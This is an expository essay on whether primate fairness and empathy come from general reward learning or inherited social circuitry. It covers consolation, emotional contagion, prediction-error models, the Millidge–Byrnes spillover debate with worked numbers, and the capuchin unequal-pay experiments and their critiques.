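# Do fairness and empathy in primates come from general learning or dedicated circuitry?

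## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

Monkeys and apes sometimes act in ways that would look like fairness, sympathy or gratitude in a person. A capuchin monkey trading tokens for cucumber refuses the cucumber once the monkey in the next cage starts getting grapes for the same work. A chimpanzee approaches the loser of a fight and hugs it. A monkey grooms a companion that groomed it earlier.

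Researchers have long disagreed about what produces such behaviour. Primates are good learners and might pick up all of these habits from their consequences, much as they learn which trees carry fruit. That would be *general learning*, which works the same way for social and non-social matters. Or primates might inherit *dedicated circuitry*, brain machinery that evolved because it produces or supports a particular social response. The two can also combine, and much of the difficulty is in working out how.

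### What the words cover

The embrace and the grooming are examples of *prosocial behaviour*, which is behaviour that benefits another individual, whatever the motive. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* (Kopp, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition that also requires the animal to act voluntarily and intend the benefit. If a monkey in a tree accidentally drops a fruit and a monkey below eats it, that does not count as prosocial under this definition. The definition still leaves the motive open, because an animal may act from several motives at once.

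*Consolation* is unsolicited friendly contact from a bystander to a distressed individual, and *reciprocity* is giving benefits to those who have given benefits before. Neither requires much thought. A monkey could reciprocate without remembering any favours if being groomed made it fonder of the groomer.

The capuchin's refusal is the standard example of *inequity aversion*, a negative response to unequal outcomes. Oberliessen and Kalenscher (2019), in *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals*, distinguish a disadvantageous form, in which an animal objects to getting less than its partner, from an advantageous form, in which it objects to getting more. But the refusal could also be *disappointment*, meaning frustration at getting less than the animal expected or could see was available, which requires no comparison with a partner.

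Empathy is harder to define. Its simplest form is *emotional contagion*, coming to feel what another feels by perceiving it. A newborn that cries on hearing another newborn cry presumably cannot tell that the other baby is the source of its distress, according to *Patterns of Contagious Yawning and Itching Differ Amongst Adults With Autistic Traits*. *Affective empathy* is feeling with another individual, and *cognitive empathy* is understanding what the other feels. Researchers differ on how broadly to use the word "empathy", so they can agree about everything a rat does and still disagree about whether it has empathy. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2018), in *Empathy is not in our genes*, limits the word to cases in which the other's emotion causes a matching emotion in the observer. Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026), in *Animal empathy reconsidered*, also include concern for the other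 and the helping that follows from it.

The ability to read another's state is separate from the motive to improve it. In an example from Newen and colleagues, an anaesthetist sees that a patient is afraid and calms the patient down without sharing the fear. People with psychopathy can read others well and use the skill to harm them. Ants help nestmates through rigid inborn behaviour that does not depend on registering anyone's feelings. Even sharing another's feeling does not by itself determine how an animal behaves. The meta-analysis *Social contagion of pain and fear results in opposite social behaviors* reports that in rodents, caught pain and caught fear lead to opposite social behaviour.

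Motives are also the harder of the two to establish. In a well-known set-up, a hungry rat frees a trapped companion from a cage before turning to the chocolate nearby. Newen and colleagues cite one experiment in which rats stopped helping when they could not meet the freed animal afterwards, which suggests that they wanted company. In another experiment they cite, rats helped even without that contact. The chimpanzee's embrace raises the same doubt, because the chimpanzee might want to calm the loser, get a hug, or stop the noise.

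### Why a trait evolved and how it works

Biologists separate the reason a behaviour spread through a population (its "ultimate" explanation) from whatever moves an individual to perform it now (its "proximate" explanation). In *With a Little Help from a Friend*, the primatologist Frans de Waal (2007) illustrates the difference with sex, which evolved because it leads to offspring, although animals, as far as anyone knows, are unaware of the connection and mate for other reasons. Helping may likewise have spread because it benefited the helper's kin or because recipients later returned the favour. Those benefits mostly come so late, if at all, that a chimpanzee could hardly have them in mind.

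So a good evolutionary account of consolation does not establish dedicated circuitry. General learning evolved too, and it might deliver the same benefits. De Waal thinks that natural selection has equipped animals with mechanisms for spontaneous helping, but one can accept his distinction and reject that conclusion. Circuitry may also evolve for one job and have its most striking effects in another. Mafessoni and Lachmann (2019), in *The complexity of understanding others as the evolutionary origin of empathy*, built a mathematical model in which animals predict what others will do by running their own circuits for the same behaviour. Unless something inhibits those circuits, the observer starts to produce the behaviour itself. On that account, contagion grew out of prediction and did not have to benefit the other animal to evolve.

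### Learning from reward

Reward learning rests on a comparison. The animal predicts how good something will be, finds out how good it is, and shifts the prediction by some fraction of the difference. Psychologists call the difference the *reward prediction error*. Write V for the prediction, R for the reward that arrives, and α for the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1:

error = R − V

new V = V + α × error

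Suppose a click comes before every grape, a grape is worth 1, and α is 0.5. At first the monkey expects nothing from the click, so V is 0 and the first grape produces an error of 1. V rises to 0.5, then to 0.75 after the second grape and 0.875 after the third. Once V is close to 1, the monkey learns almost nothing from further grapes. If a piece of cucumber worth 0.3 now follows the click, the error is about −0.7 and V drops. This arithmetic does not depend on whether another monkey is present, which is why disappointment is so hard to rule out as an alternative to inequity aversion.

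Much of the case for prediction error comes from an experiment on rats by the psychologist Leon Kamin, as Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, recount. Kamin taught rats that one signal predicted an outcome and then presented a second signal alongside it. The rats learned nothing about the second signal, although the outcome followed it just as closely. The first signal already predicted the outcome in full and left no error to learn from. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner built a formal model on this principle in the 1970s, and in the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended it to rewards that lie further ahead:

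error = R + γ × V(next situation) − V(present situation)

Here γ, also between 0 and 1, discounts future rewards. A situation that leads to something good becomes valuable itself. If sitting near a certain companion usually ends in grooming, the companion's approach gains value of its own.

In the 1990s Schultz, Dayan and Montague found a close match in macaque brains. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons they recorded fired more at an unexpected reward, held steady at a fully predicted one, and fired less when an expected reward did not come. But Dudhabhate and Costa later described dopamine neurons with quite different firing patterns. Animals also learn things that bring no reward at the time, such as the layout of a place they have explored. So reward learning is only one part of general learning, though it is the best understood.

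### Where something could be built in

A general learner must start with signals to learn about, something that counts as reward, and a way of updating. Evolution could have adapted any of these to social life.

The first question is what an animal notices. *Mind the fish* describes how mammals process social odours through the vomeronasal system, which runs in parallel with the main system for smell. In *Social and asocial learning in zebrafish*, Pinho, Cunliffe and colleagues (2023) looked for a similar division in learning. They taught some zebrafish to find food using a picture of a fish and others using a picture of a circle. Both groups learned at the same rate, but the brain regions active in each group were partly different. An analysis of which regions worked together found a learning module shared by both groups and an extra module for the social picture. This is consistent with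 specialised inputs feeding a common learning process, although the method measured brain activity while the fish recalled the lesson and may have missed differences in how they learned it.

Evolution could also have shaped what an animal finds rewarding. A *built-in reward* is something an animal finds good or bad without having learned to, such as sweet taste or pain. Built-in rewards may include more than food and injury. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues recall the psychologist Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys, which worked at mechanical puzzles for hours with no outside reward. An influential theory of the time traced such curiosity to hunger and other bodily needs, but the evidence went against it. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring brings relief. Exploring also stays appealing when it brings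 no food, whereas a learned reward fades unless the thing it predicts keeps turning up. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution made exploration rewarding in its own right. The sight of a companion calming down could be a built-in reward too, or it could equally be a learned one, if calm companions are the ones that groom and do not bite.

The learning process itself is the remaining candidate. Animals form some associations more readily than others, a bias biologists call *prepared learning*. Reader (2016) reports in *Animal social learning* that fruit flies readily evolve this bias in the laboratory. Heyes looked for such a bias in empathy, a tendency to link another's distress with one's own distress more readily than with pleasure, and found no evidence of one. In a 1982 experiment by Englis and colleagues, adults were trained to associate another person's distress with pleasant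 experiences. After only 16 trials, they responded to that distress with indifference or something like sadism. This counts against a strong bias in adults but leaves open what infants find easy to learn.

The same behavior can therefore depend on both dedicated circuitry and learning. Suppose chimpanzees inherited nothing for consolation except a dislike of hearing a companion scream. Each would still have to learn by trial and error that an embrace stops the screaming and a slap does not, so the embrace would be learned even though the reward behind it was dedicated. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) makes the general point that although learned rewards depend heavily on the environment, built-in rewards strongly constrain them.

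The reverse combination is also possible. Heyes holds that the machinery for matching another's emotion is specialised and sits in particular circuits, but that general learning assembles it during each individual's life. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* contains a similar argument that people inherit only general preferences about whom to copy and get the specifically social ones from culture. A mechanism that is specialised in an adult brain may therefore not have evolved as a specialised mechanism.

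### What different kinds of evidence can show

This makes several popular arguments weaker than they look, including the argument from early appearance. Within three days of birth, human babies cry when they hear other newborns cry, and they do so more than when they hear equally loud white noise. Heyes replies that by then a baby has often heard itself cry, always while distressed, and could have linked the sound with the feeling. Newborns also respond more to newborn cries than to those of older infants, as one would expect if they had learned from hearing themselves. A sharper test is whether babies respond most to recordings of their own cries, but studies conflict on this.

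Finding a trait in related species is just as ambiguous, because related species share general learning too. Researchers have reported emotional contagion in pigs, dogs, birds and rodents. These animals all face danger in company, so each can perceive alarm in others while alarmed itself.

Activity in a brain area during a social task also doesn't show whether the area evolved for that task or acquired its role through learning. Frith (2007), in *The social brain?*, suggested a role for the medial prefrontal cortex, which is consistently active when people think about minds, but added that the processes involved are not specifically social, since people can apply them elsewhere. Vogel and Lockwood (2023), in *Normative Processing Needs Multiple Levels of Explanation*, argue that researchers should test separately whether the computation is specialised and whether the brain area is. For example,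 two areas might use the same learning rule, one for social information and the other for food. Experience can also change what an area responds to. Some motor areas are active both when people perform an action and when they watch it, and training people to see one action while doing another weakens or even reverses that match. Heyes acknowledges that nobody had tested whether emotion areas come to respond to both one's own and other people's emotions in the same way.

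Better evidence comes from removing possible causes of a behavior, and experimenters can start with the simpler ones. Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016), in *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, gave one group of chimpanzees an action that released food to a partner, while for another group the same action kept food from the partner. The chimpanzees took part regardless of the effect, so what looked like help in the first group was a by-product of the task. This kind of control can show whether there is a social response to explain, but not whether that response comes from general learning or dedicated circuitry.

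Rearing studies raise animals without a particular experience to see whether a response still develops. If the response appears in full in an animal that never had the chance to learn it, something built in must be responsible. A missing response is weaker evidence for learning, because instincts also need a suitable environment to develop. Sperber, in *Instinct or gadget*, finds that Heyes says very little about this. For example, rats freeze on seeing another rat receive shocks only if they have been shocked themselves, which fits learning but doesn't rule out an instinct. A deficit in only some abilities is more informative. Pinho and colleagues note that mice that lose their mothers early do badly at social learning but normally at spatial learning. However, these mice may still learn from others in the usual way and just pay them less attention.

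If a brain injury abolished consolation in an ape that still learned normally about food, the lost tissue would have to contribute something that learning about food does not need. Real injuries seldom affect one ability so selectively. Damage to the anterior insula, a region folded inside the brain's outer surface, impairs people's ability to feel disgust and to recognize it in others. We cannot tell from an adult's injury whether the region evolved to serve both abilities or came to serve both through years of feeling disgusted alongside other disgusted people.

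The builder of an artificial learner can leave out the suspected dedicated circuitry and know that it is missing. Heyes describes a robot baby, developed by Watanabe and colleagues, whose human caregiver imitated its facial expressions. The robot linked each expression it saw with its own internal state at the time, and later responded to smiles and frowns with matching expressions and states. It learned the link between seen and felt emotion, though it relied on stored information to tell expressions apart. Such a result shows that general learning can be enough, given those inputs. Only studies of chimpanzees can show whether they develop this response the same way.

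## Can concern for others arise from ordinary reward learning? Arguments and models

For a chimpanzee to comfort the loser of a fight, the loser's distress has to affect the chimpanzee in a way that makes an embrace worth the effort. Several theorists have tried to explain the effect, the motivation to act on it, or both through abilities a mammal needs anyway, which are perceiving, acting, and learning what is good for it. They disagree about how much evolution had to add to these abilities.

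### Perceiving a state by having it

Some cells in a macaque's premotor cortex, a region that plans movements, fire both when the monkey grasps something and when it watches someone else do so. These cells are called *mirror neurons*. In *Empathy*, Preston and de Waal (2001) treat this overlap between perceiving and doing as a general design feature of nervous systems and extend it to emotion, calling the result the *perception-action model*.

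Suppose a monkey notices a companion screaming. The sight and sound activate the same pattern of nerve activity that occurs when the monkey itself is distressed, along with whatever it has stored about this companion and this kind of situation. Those patterns then set off the bodily responses of distress, such as a faster heartbeat, unless something inhibits these responses. An adult can hear a baby cry without bursting into tears because the prefrontal cortex, as it matures, comes to inhibit the response.

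The same principle also covers much behaviour that nobody would call empathy. When one captive hyena drinks, a hyena that sees it has a 70 per cent chance of drinking within the next few minutes. Preston and de Waal think shared representations evolved because they save storage and produce fast, sensible reactions, such as fleeing when a neighbour flees. *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* likewise describes them as a by-product of efficient reuse. The model therefore doesn't fit neatly under either general learning or dedicated circuitry. The mechanism is inherited, but it did not originally evolve to produce concern, although Preston and de Waal think group life later refined it.

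They also distinguish responding *with* another animal, such as becoming distressed at its distress, from responding *to* it, such as by embracing it. Matching another's distress does not by itself produce an embrace. In experiments from the early 1960s, a rat pressed a bar to lower a companion hanging in a harness, and stayed close to it. When the companion was receiving electric shocks, rats retreated to the far corner and crouched there instead of pressing the bar that would have ended the shocks. Preston and de Waal's explanation is that the shocks upset the onlookers too much for them to help. That may be right, but it means that more shared distress can produce less help.

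De Waal and Preston later arranged the forms of empathy in layers, like a Russian doll. As Newen and colleagues describe it, the perception-action mechanism and emotional contagion form the core, sympathetic concern and consolation are built around that, and perspective-taking and targeted helping form the outer layer. Preston and de Waal's example of targeted helping, which is help fitted to what the other needs, is Kuni, a bonobo at an English zoo who caught a starling, carried it to the top of a tree, and unfolded its wings before throwing it into the air. Newen and colleagues accept the core mechanism but reject the strict order, because people with psychopathy can be very good at perspective-taking without the shared feeling it is supposed to be built on.

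### Learning to match

Heyes classes Preston and de Waal as nativists, who think that animals inherit a tendency to respond to others' distress with distress. In their own text, they are less committed to this view, and allow that experience tunes the circuits and that conditioning is compatible with their model. Heyes tries to explain something they leave unexplained, which is why seeing a wince should evoke pain in the observer rather than hunger or delight.

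Her answer, *Learned Matching*, is ordinary association. An infant that repeatedly perceives an expression while feeling a certain emotion links the two, and afterwards the expression can bring on the emotion. Most of these links pair an expression with the matching emotion because the infant's surroundings supply far more matches than mismatches, not because the learning process favors matches.

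One source is the infant itself, which hears its own cries while it is upset. A baby doesn't see its own expression, so for faces Heyes relies on caregivers who imitate the baby. In the studies she cites, Western infants spend about 65 per cent of their waking hours face to face with a caregiver. During that time, one copies the other's behaviour about once a minute, and in 79 per cent of cases the adult does the copying. Mothers mirror anger and sadness as well as joy. The remaining source is events that animals experience together, such as danger.

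Heyes explains mirror neurons in the same way. A cell that at first only helps to produce a grasp becomes linked to the sight of grasping because the monkey often sees grasping while it grasps. The best support comes from the retraining experiments described earlier, but those tested movement, and extending the explanation to emotion is still conjecture. If it does extend to emotion, finding mirror neurons for an emotion would not be evidence for or against empathy being inherited.

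One argument for inheritance has weakened since Preston and de Waal wrote. They relied on reports that newborn humans copy facial expressions, which newborns could hardly have learned to do. Heyes cites a later study that tested more than 100 infants on 11 gestures at one, three, six and nine weeks of age and found no evidence of imitation in newborns.

Heyes's claim that rats catch fear from other rats only after being shocked themselves is less secure than it looks. She supports it partly with a 1959 experiment by Church, but in Preston and de Waal's account of that experiment, even rats that had never been shocked pressed a food bar less while a companion was being shocked, though the effect soon wore off. Rats that had been shocked earlier reacted more, and rats whose shocks had coincided with a companion's reacted most. Associative learning would produce that ordering, but the brief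 reaction of the unshocked rats does not fit the claim that rats must first be shocked themselves. Heyes could answer that any laboratory rat has been hurt at some time and heard itself squeal, or that sudden squealing startles a rat whatever it means.

Other findings, such as stronger contagion between familiar animals, fit both accounts. Preston and de Waal's explanation is that animals have richer representations of those they know and depend on them more. Heyes points out that a rat has also experienced most of its frights alongside its cage mates.

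Heyes offers Learned Matching as a theory of emotional contagion, not of kindness. In her account, slower, controlled processes determine the response to a caught emotion. These processes draw on the results of past actions and may lead to comforting the other individual or thwarting it. A chimpanzee that catches the loser's distress has a reason to end its own discomfort, and it could do so by comforting the loser or by walking away.

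### Spillover from self to other

A more ambitious proposal is that reward learning can also produce concern for others. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (Beren Millidge, 2023) starts from the fact that a brain's built-in rewards are few and simple, while the situations an animal can meet or imagine are practically endless. The animal cannot sample them all, so it needs a *learned reward model*, which predicts from experience how rewarding a new situation will be.

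The reward model's input is a compressed internal description of the world, rather than raw sights and sounds, and similar situations have similar codes in it. An efficient description will have one concept of being hugged, whoever is getting the hug, because keeping separate concepts for oneself and for others would take at least twice the storage and twice the experience. If "I am being hugged" and "you are being hugged" have nearly the same code, a reward model trained on the first will also assign value to the second, so an animal with entirely selfish built-in rewards would be pleased by another's good fortune.

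Millidge regards this as close to the perception-action model, but he adds that nothing special had to evolve. He thinks a similar spillover occurs in a separate system, centred on the amygdala, that predicts pain and other bodily reactions. That would explain why people flinch at someone else's injury. Understanding what others think is different because it improves prediction whether or not one cares about them, and a purely selfish planner could do it perfectly.

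On this view, indifference needs explaining more than empathy does. Millidge suggests that evolution often reduced a natural empathy to exclude rivals and outsiders. He cites a brain-recording study of Israeli and Palestinian adolescents in which both groups at first responded to suffering on either side, then suppressed their response to the other side's. This is consistent with an automatic reaction that is later inhibited, although an early brain response is not the same as a wish to help.

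Steven Byrnes (2024), in *Against empathy-by-default*, replies that Millidge has left out the later stages of learning. Tofu and feta look alike and are both eaten with a fork, so a child who loves tofu may well be pleased by a first sight of feta. Once the child takes a bite, feelings about feta depend on feta itself, and adults don't like one because they like the other. Byrnes argues that "I am eating tofu" and "Ahmed is eating tofu" are at least as easy to tell apart, because the learner's stomach fills only in the first case. Whenever the reward model predicts a reward from Ahmed's meal, no reward comes, and the error corrects the model.

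Byrnes accepts that some overlap survives. The concept of tofu stays active in both cases because it is needed to understand both, but the borrowed value disappears. If he is right, finding cells that respond to both one's own happiness and a friend's would not by itself show concern for the friend.

### The dispute in numbers

The prediction-error rule from the previous section shows what is at stake. Describe each event by two features: "hug", which is present whenever anyone gets a hug, and "other", which is present when the one getting it is somebody else. Each feature carries a weight, and the predicted value of an event is the sum of the weights of the features present:

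value of my own hug = w(hug)

value of another's hug = w(hug) + w(other)

After each event, every weight that took part moves by 0.2 times the error. Suppose an infant has had many hugs, each worth 1, and has never seen anyone else get one. Its weights are 1 and 0, so it values another's hug at 1, which is Millidge's spillover at full strength. The infant then sees another infant hugged and gets no reward. After that, its own hugs alternate with hugs it sees another infant get.

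| Event | Error | w(hug) | w(other) | Value of another's hug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sees another hugged | −1 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Gets a hug | 0.20 | 0.84 | −0.20 | 0.64 |
| Sees another hugged | −0.64 | 0.71 | −0.33 | 0.38 |
| Gets a hug | 0.29 | 0.77 | −0.33 | 0.44 |
| Sees another hugged | −0.44 | 0.68 | −0.42 | 0.26 |
| In the long run | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

One disappointment removes two-fifths of the value the infant places on seeing another's hug, and repeated disappointments eventually remove the rest. The infant's own hugs also lose some value, because the error changes both weights, but being hugged again restores it. If the infant only watched from then on, the weights would settle at 0.5 and −0.5, and it would expect its own hugs to be worth half their actual value.

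Byrnes is right about where this kind of learning ends up, but perhaps too confident about the speed. He writes that the spillover would not last even five minutes, but in this example about 0.08 of the value remains after ten observations. The pace depends on the learning rate and on how much the two descriptions overlap. The rule is also too crude to take literally. With a weight of −1 for "other" learned from hugs, it would assign another's injury a lower value than one's own. A real brain would have to learn that another's hugs and injuries both bring it nothing.

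If the infant also has a built-in reward of 0.3 for seeing another infant hugged, the value of seeing the hug no longer falls to zero. The infant predicts 1 at the first observation but gets 0.3, so the value drops to 0.72. The weights settle at 1 and −0.7, where the prediction matches the reward, and the value stays at 0.3 for as long as the built-in reward does.

### What might keep the value from fading

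Byrnes had raised this objection in 2023 in the discussion under Millidge's essay, using chocolate instead of tofu as the example. He added that adults still feel for others, so something must stop the correction. Millidge replied that he thought people do lose a lot of empathy with age and exposure, as the correction would imply. He suggested that when they keep it, the brain passes the spillover signal to a further mechanism, which checks whether the other individual is a friend or an enemy and then issues a real reward or punishment.

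That second part undercuts much of the original claim. If the mechanism is inborn, it is dedicated circuitry, and spillover is only its input. Millidge allows that the mechanism might be learned, but then something has to train it, and a learner rewarded only by its own food and comfort has no reason to keep rewarding itself for a friend's. This leaves a weaker but still interesting claim, that evolution did not have to build a sense of others' feelings from nothing, because general learning supplied a signal that evolution could amplify or reverse.

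The correction could also fail if the reward model could not tell self from other. Without the "other" feature in the example, the learner would assign a single value to all hugs, and that value would stay near 0.5 if its own hugs and others' hugs were equally common. Its concern for others would last, but it would undervalue its own hugs by half. Byrnes doubts that a brain could keep such an obvious difference out of its reward model, and it is hard to see how an animal that could not tell self from other would feed itself.

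Flinching is a better case for durable spillover. Even adults wince when they see someone punched in the stomach. Byrnes suggests that the learning process barely corrects such false alarms because they do so little harm. If a flash at the edge of vision has a 2 per cent chance of preceding a blow, it is worth tensing fifty times to be ready once. This might let responses to others' pain outlast responses to others' pleasure without any dedicated social circuitry. But wincing takes little effort, while a monkey that gives up food to spare another suffers a large, repeated loss that it can learn from.

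The most serious challenge to Byrnes comes from cases where the spillover is not a mistake. A commenter on his essay described a very social animal whose young can't look after themselves, so that an individual does well when those around it do well. In the worked example, if an infant that sees another hugged is itself hugged next three times in ten, and a hug is worth 1, the average reward is 0.3, ignoring the delay. The infant therefore learns to value the sight of another's hug at 0.3. No mechanism specific to hugs had to evolve, and as long as the pattern holds, the learned value looks the same as a built-in reward.

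Learned and inborn concern should differ once circumstances change. Byrnes points out that children have good reason to want their parents healthy, but that this reason largely lapses when they can support themselves. Learned concern should then lapse too, just as people drop a childhood bedtime or start driving when they are old enough. It should also stay limited to the people it was learned with, since a child who calls two adults "mom and dad" does not go on to call everyone that. Another participant, Matthew Barnett, answered that people turn some useful habits into moral principles, which they keep after the habits stop being useful. Byrnes replied that nobody does this with comfortable shoes or bookmarks, however reliably useful they are. He suspects that the habits that do become moral depend on an inborn drive to win the approval of people we admire.

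The commenter's case is more helpful with monkeys than Barnett's answer, which relies on moral teaching. Many primates live for years among the same few companions, so the association between a partner's welfare and their own may never stop holding. Lasting concern for a grooming partner is therefore weak evidence of a built-in reward. Concern for a stranger, or for a former ally that can no longer reciprocate, would be much stronger evidence.

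### Evolved social rewards

Byrnes himself thinks evolution supplied rewards that depend on how others feel. He set out this view in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and was still revising it in a preprint of May 2026. It is hard to explain how an inborn circuit could detect others' feelings. The hypothalamus and brainstem, where he places built-in rewards, can recognise simple patterns such as a scuttling shape, but they have no access to the meaning of a learned concept like "my friend is miserable", which each brain stores in its own way.

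He proposes a route in several steps. Inborn detectors for faces, voices and ways of moving together switch on a signal for "thinking of a member of my own species". Through learning, the signal also comes on when the other individual is absent and merely thought about. The signal briefly, for a fraction of a second, turns attention away from the animal's own bodily sensations, so any feeling the brain represents in that moment is likely to be the one it associates with the other individual. Predictors trained on the animal's own feelings take this feeling as input. Learning in them is switched off during that moment, so they never learn to distinguish the other's feeling from the animal's own.

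The circuit then converts the reading into reward. If the other counts as a friend, its pleasure is rewarding and its distress is punishing, and for an enemy the reverse is true. The effect is stronger when the encounter feels more important. This part of the design addresses a weakness in any theory that equates empathy with copying, which is that modelling a feeling does not determine how one reacts to it. A chess player may chuckle, for example, on foreseeing an opponent's dismay.

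*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) uses fear of spiders to explain why generalisation has to happen before the reward is issued. If inborn circuits punished only the sight of a spider, a person could close their eyes and feel better, and would soon learn that a spider out of sight is harmless. If the learned predictor can itself trigger the punishment, thinking of the spider stays unpleasant and the fear persists. The same mechanism lets people keep caring about a friend in another country.

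This kind of reward would not always produce kindness. Because a friend's suffering is punishing, one can escape the punishment by helping, but also by looking away or deciding that the sufferer is not really a friend. The behavior of the rat that crouched in the far corner would fit this account well, but plain fear would also explain it.

Byrnes says he is less confident in the more specific parts of his proposal. He can only guess which cells carry the "own species" signal, and he accepts that a rat might manage with something much simpler, such as finding another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. His case against spillover is stronger than his case for this circuit, because even if learning removes borrowed value, many different built-in rewards could take its place.

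### Where the accounts come apart

Rearing experiments could distinguish these accounts if researchers tracked infants' responses over time. Millidge's argument implies that an infant that has often been hugged, but has never seen anyone else hugged, should be pleased the first time it sees this. Byrnes agrees, but expects the response to then decline to whatever level a built-in reward supports. For facial expressions, Learned Matching implies the opposite pattern. The infant's feelings should not match the expressions it sees at first, but should match them steadily more as it sees expressions that coincide with its own feelings. Learned Matching also implies that an infant without those experiences should still catch distress from others' cries, because it has heard its own.

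A deficit after isolation would be weaker evidence for learning, because Preston and de Waal also hold that empathy needs responsive mothering to develop, and they cite monkeys reared alone that were poor at sending and reading expressions. Heyes cites the children of depressed mothers, who experience less mirroring and show less empathy, but these children also share their mothers' genes. A reversed upbringing would be a better test. If caregivers always met an infant's distress with a smile, Learned Matching implies that smiles would come to upset the infant, whereas an inherited link between expressions and feelings should resist the training. This would be unethical to try on a child, but it could be tried on a robot.

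The accounts also suggest that brain damage should have different effects, though both the perception-action model and Learned Matching can explain why damage might impair both feeling and recognising an emotion, as with disgust. Preston and de Waal expect damage to regions needed for learning to do the most harm early in life, and damage to regions that store what has been learned to do the most harm late in life. Millidge expects a loss of concern to accompany wider trouble in learning from reward and punishment. He interprets psychopathy this way, citing its links to an underactive amygdala and poor learning from punishment. Only Byrnes's account suggests that losing a small group of cells in the hypothalamus or brainstem would remove sympathy without impairing an animal's learning about food.

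Artificial learners offer the most direct test of spillover. The robot baby described earlier demonstrates Learned Matching, but it had no chance to help anyone. Millidge predicts that agents trained among other agents will develop units resembling mirror neurons, and that some concern for others will arise wherever a learned reward model works on a general model of the world. He is unsure whether more capable agents would extend that concern more widely or distinguish more sharply between self and other. Byrnes expects any such concern to vanish with training unless the designers reward it. But his argument assumes that learning never stops, as in a living brain. An artificial system that stopped learning before it had seen much of what happens to others could keep its spillover indefinitely.

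## Experiments in which one animal is paid less than another

Inequity aversion implies that an animal will be less willing to accept cucumber when its companion gets a grape. This is nearly the opposite of what caring about the companion implies, since a caring animal should be pleased by the companion's grape. Inequity aversion is hard to test because a grape can make an animal less willing to accept cucumber even when no companion is present.

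### The capuchin experiment

De Waal and his fellow primatologist Sarah Brosnan published the first test on a non-human animal, *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003). Their brown capuchins had spent two years trading small rocks for food. In this *token exchange task*, the experimenter gives a monkey a rock, then holds out a hand and gives the monkey food if it returns the rock. The monkey can refuse by not handing back the rock or by not eating the food. According to Science News' *Unfair Trade*, the monkeys completed about 95 per cent of their ordinary trades.

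In a preliminary trial, only females balked at unequal rewards, so the main experiment used five females. The experimenters always offered each female cucumber in trade and varied what happened in the next compartment.

| Condition | Next door | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Partner trades for cucumber | Lowest of the four |
| Inequality | Partner trades for a grape | 43% |
| Effort control | Partner gets a grape for nothing | About 80% |
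| Food control | No partner; a grape goes into the empty compartment | 49% |

The results in the last row caused an argument. The psychologist Clive Wynne pointed out that the monkeys refused at least as often when nobody was getting the grape and so there was no inequity to object to (Fletcher, 2008, *Attending to the Outcome of Others*).

In a 2004 reply, Brosnan and de Waal said that their claim rested on how refusals changed during a session. Refusals became more frequent from trial to trial when a partner was present and less frequent when the other compartment was empty. Their original test could not have confirmed this with only five animals, because even if all five changed in the same direction, the probability of that happening by chance would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. They therefore compared the slopes of the trends and got a probability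 below 0.001. But they report 69 degrees of freedom, which is what 25 trials in each of three conditions would give, so the comparison seems to treat trials, not monkeys, as the independent observations. The result is good evidence about these five capuchins but much weaker evidence about capuchins in general.

The trend also has more than one explanation. A monkey may keep expecting a grape while it watches its partner eat them, but gradually stop expecting one when the grapes lie in an empty compartment. Brosnan and de Waal (2014) later wrote that monkeys mostly ignored better food that was merely visible, which is hard to reconcile with the 49 per cent refusal rate in the food control.

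### Refusing does not make the outcome fairer

Brosnan and de Waal took their definition of inequity aversion from two economists. In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, defined it as a willingness to give up some payoff to bring about a more equal outcome. For two players, they score an outcome like this:

score = own pay − α × max(other's pay − own pay, 0) − β × max(own pay − other's pay, 0)

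The α term measures how much a person dislikes being behind, which one can think of as envy, and the β term measures how much they dislike being ahead. Each term is zero when it does not apply. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1, and no larger than α, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

Only envy matters for the capuchin with the cucumber. Suppose cucumber is worth 1, a grape is worth 4, and α is 0.5:

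accept: 1 − 0.5 × (4 − 1) = −0.5

refuse: 0 − 0.5 × (4 − 0) = −2

By refusing, the monkey loses its cucumber and widens the gap from 3 to 4. Accepting always beats refusing by 1 + α, so a more envious monkey (one with a higher α) has even more reason to accept. According to this formula, an inequity-averse capuchin should eat the cucumber.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made this objection in 2004, as Fletcher recounts. Brosnan and de Waal had compared their task with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split some money and the other can veto the split, leaving both with nothing. If the capuchin's refusal had also cancelled its partner's grape, refusing would have scored 0, which is better than −0.5, but the partner kept its grape.

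Brosnan and de Waal replied that the monkeys could not change the division, and that the experiment was meant to find out whether monkeys would at least recognise inequality. They were looking for evolutionary precursors of the human response and listed three: noticing that rewards differ, reacting badly when someone else gets a better one, and making a sacrifice to change the other's outcome. Their experiment mainly concerned the second.

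That answer is reasonable, but it drops the most distinctive part of the economic definition. The capuchins were upset or protesting, not giving up a reward to make outcomes more equal, so the experiment has to show that the partner's better reward was the cause.

### Other reasons to refuse cucumber

The simplest alternative explanation is disappointment about the food, because a monkey that can see grapes may come to expect one. Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues (2023) review the evidence in *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour*. Dubreuil and colleagues found that capuchins refused food most often when grapes piled up in view, not when a partner ate them. Bräuer and colleagues found that apes refused less food when a companion was getting something better. Their chimpanzees also begged from the experimenter, which would fit with hoping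 for the better food. Brosnan objected that such experiments gave food away, and that animals mind unequal rewards only when they have worked for them.

Monkeys can also compare a reward with what they themselves got before. In 1928 the psychologist Otto Tinklepaugh let monkeys watch him hide a piece of banana under a cup, then secretly replaced it with lettuce. Monkeys that would normally eat lettuce searched for the banana and often left the lettuce where it was. In the capuchin experiment, the same animals served as both subject and partner, so a monkey getting cucumber might have gotten grapes in an earlier session. Roma and colleagues tested eight capuchins without switching their roles and found low refusal rates.

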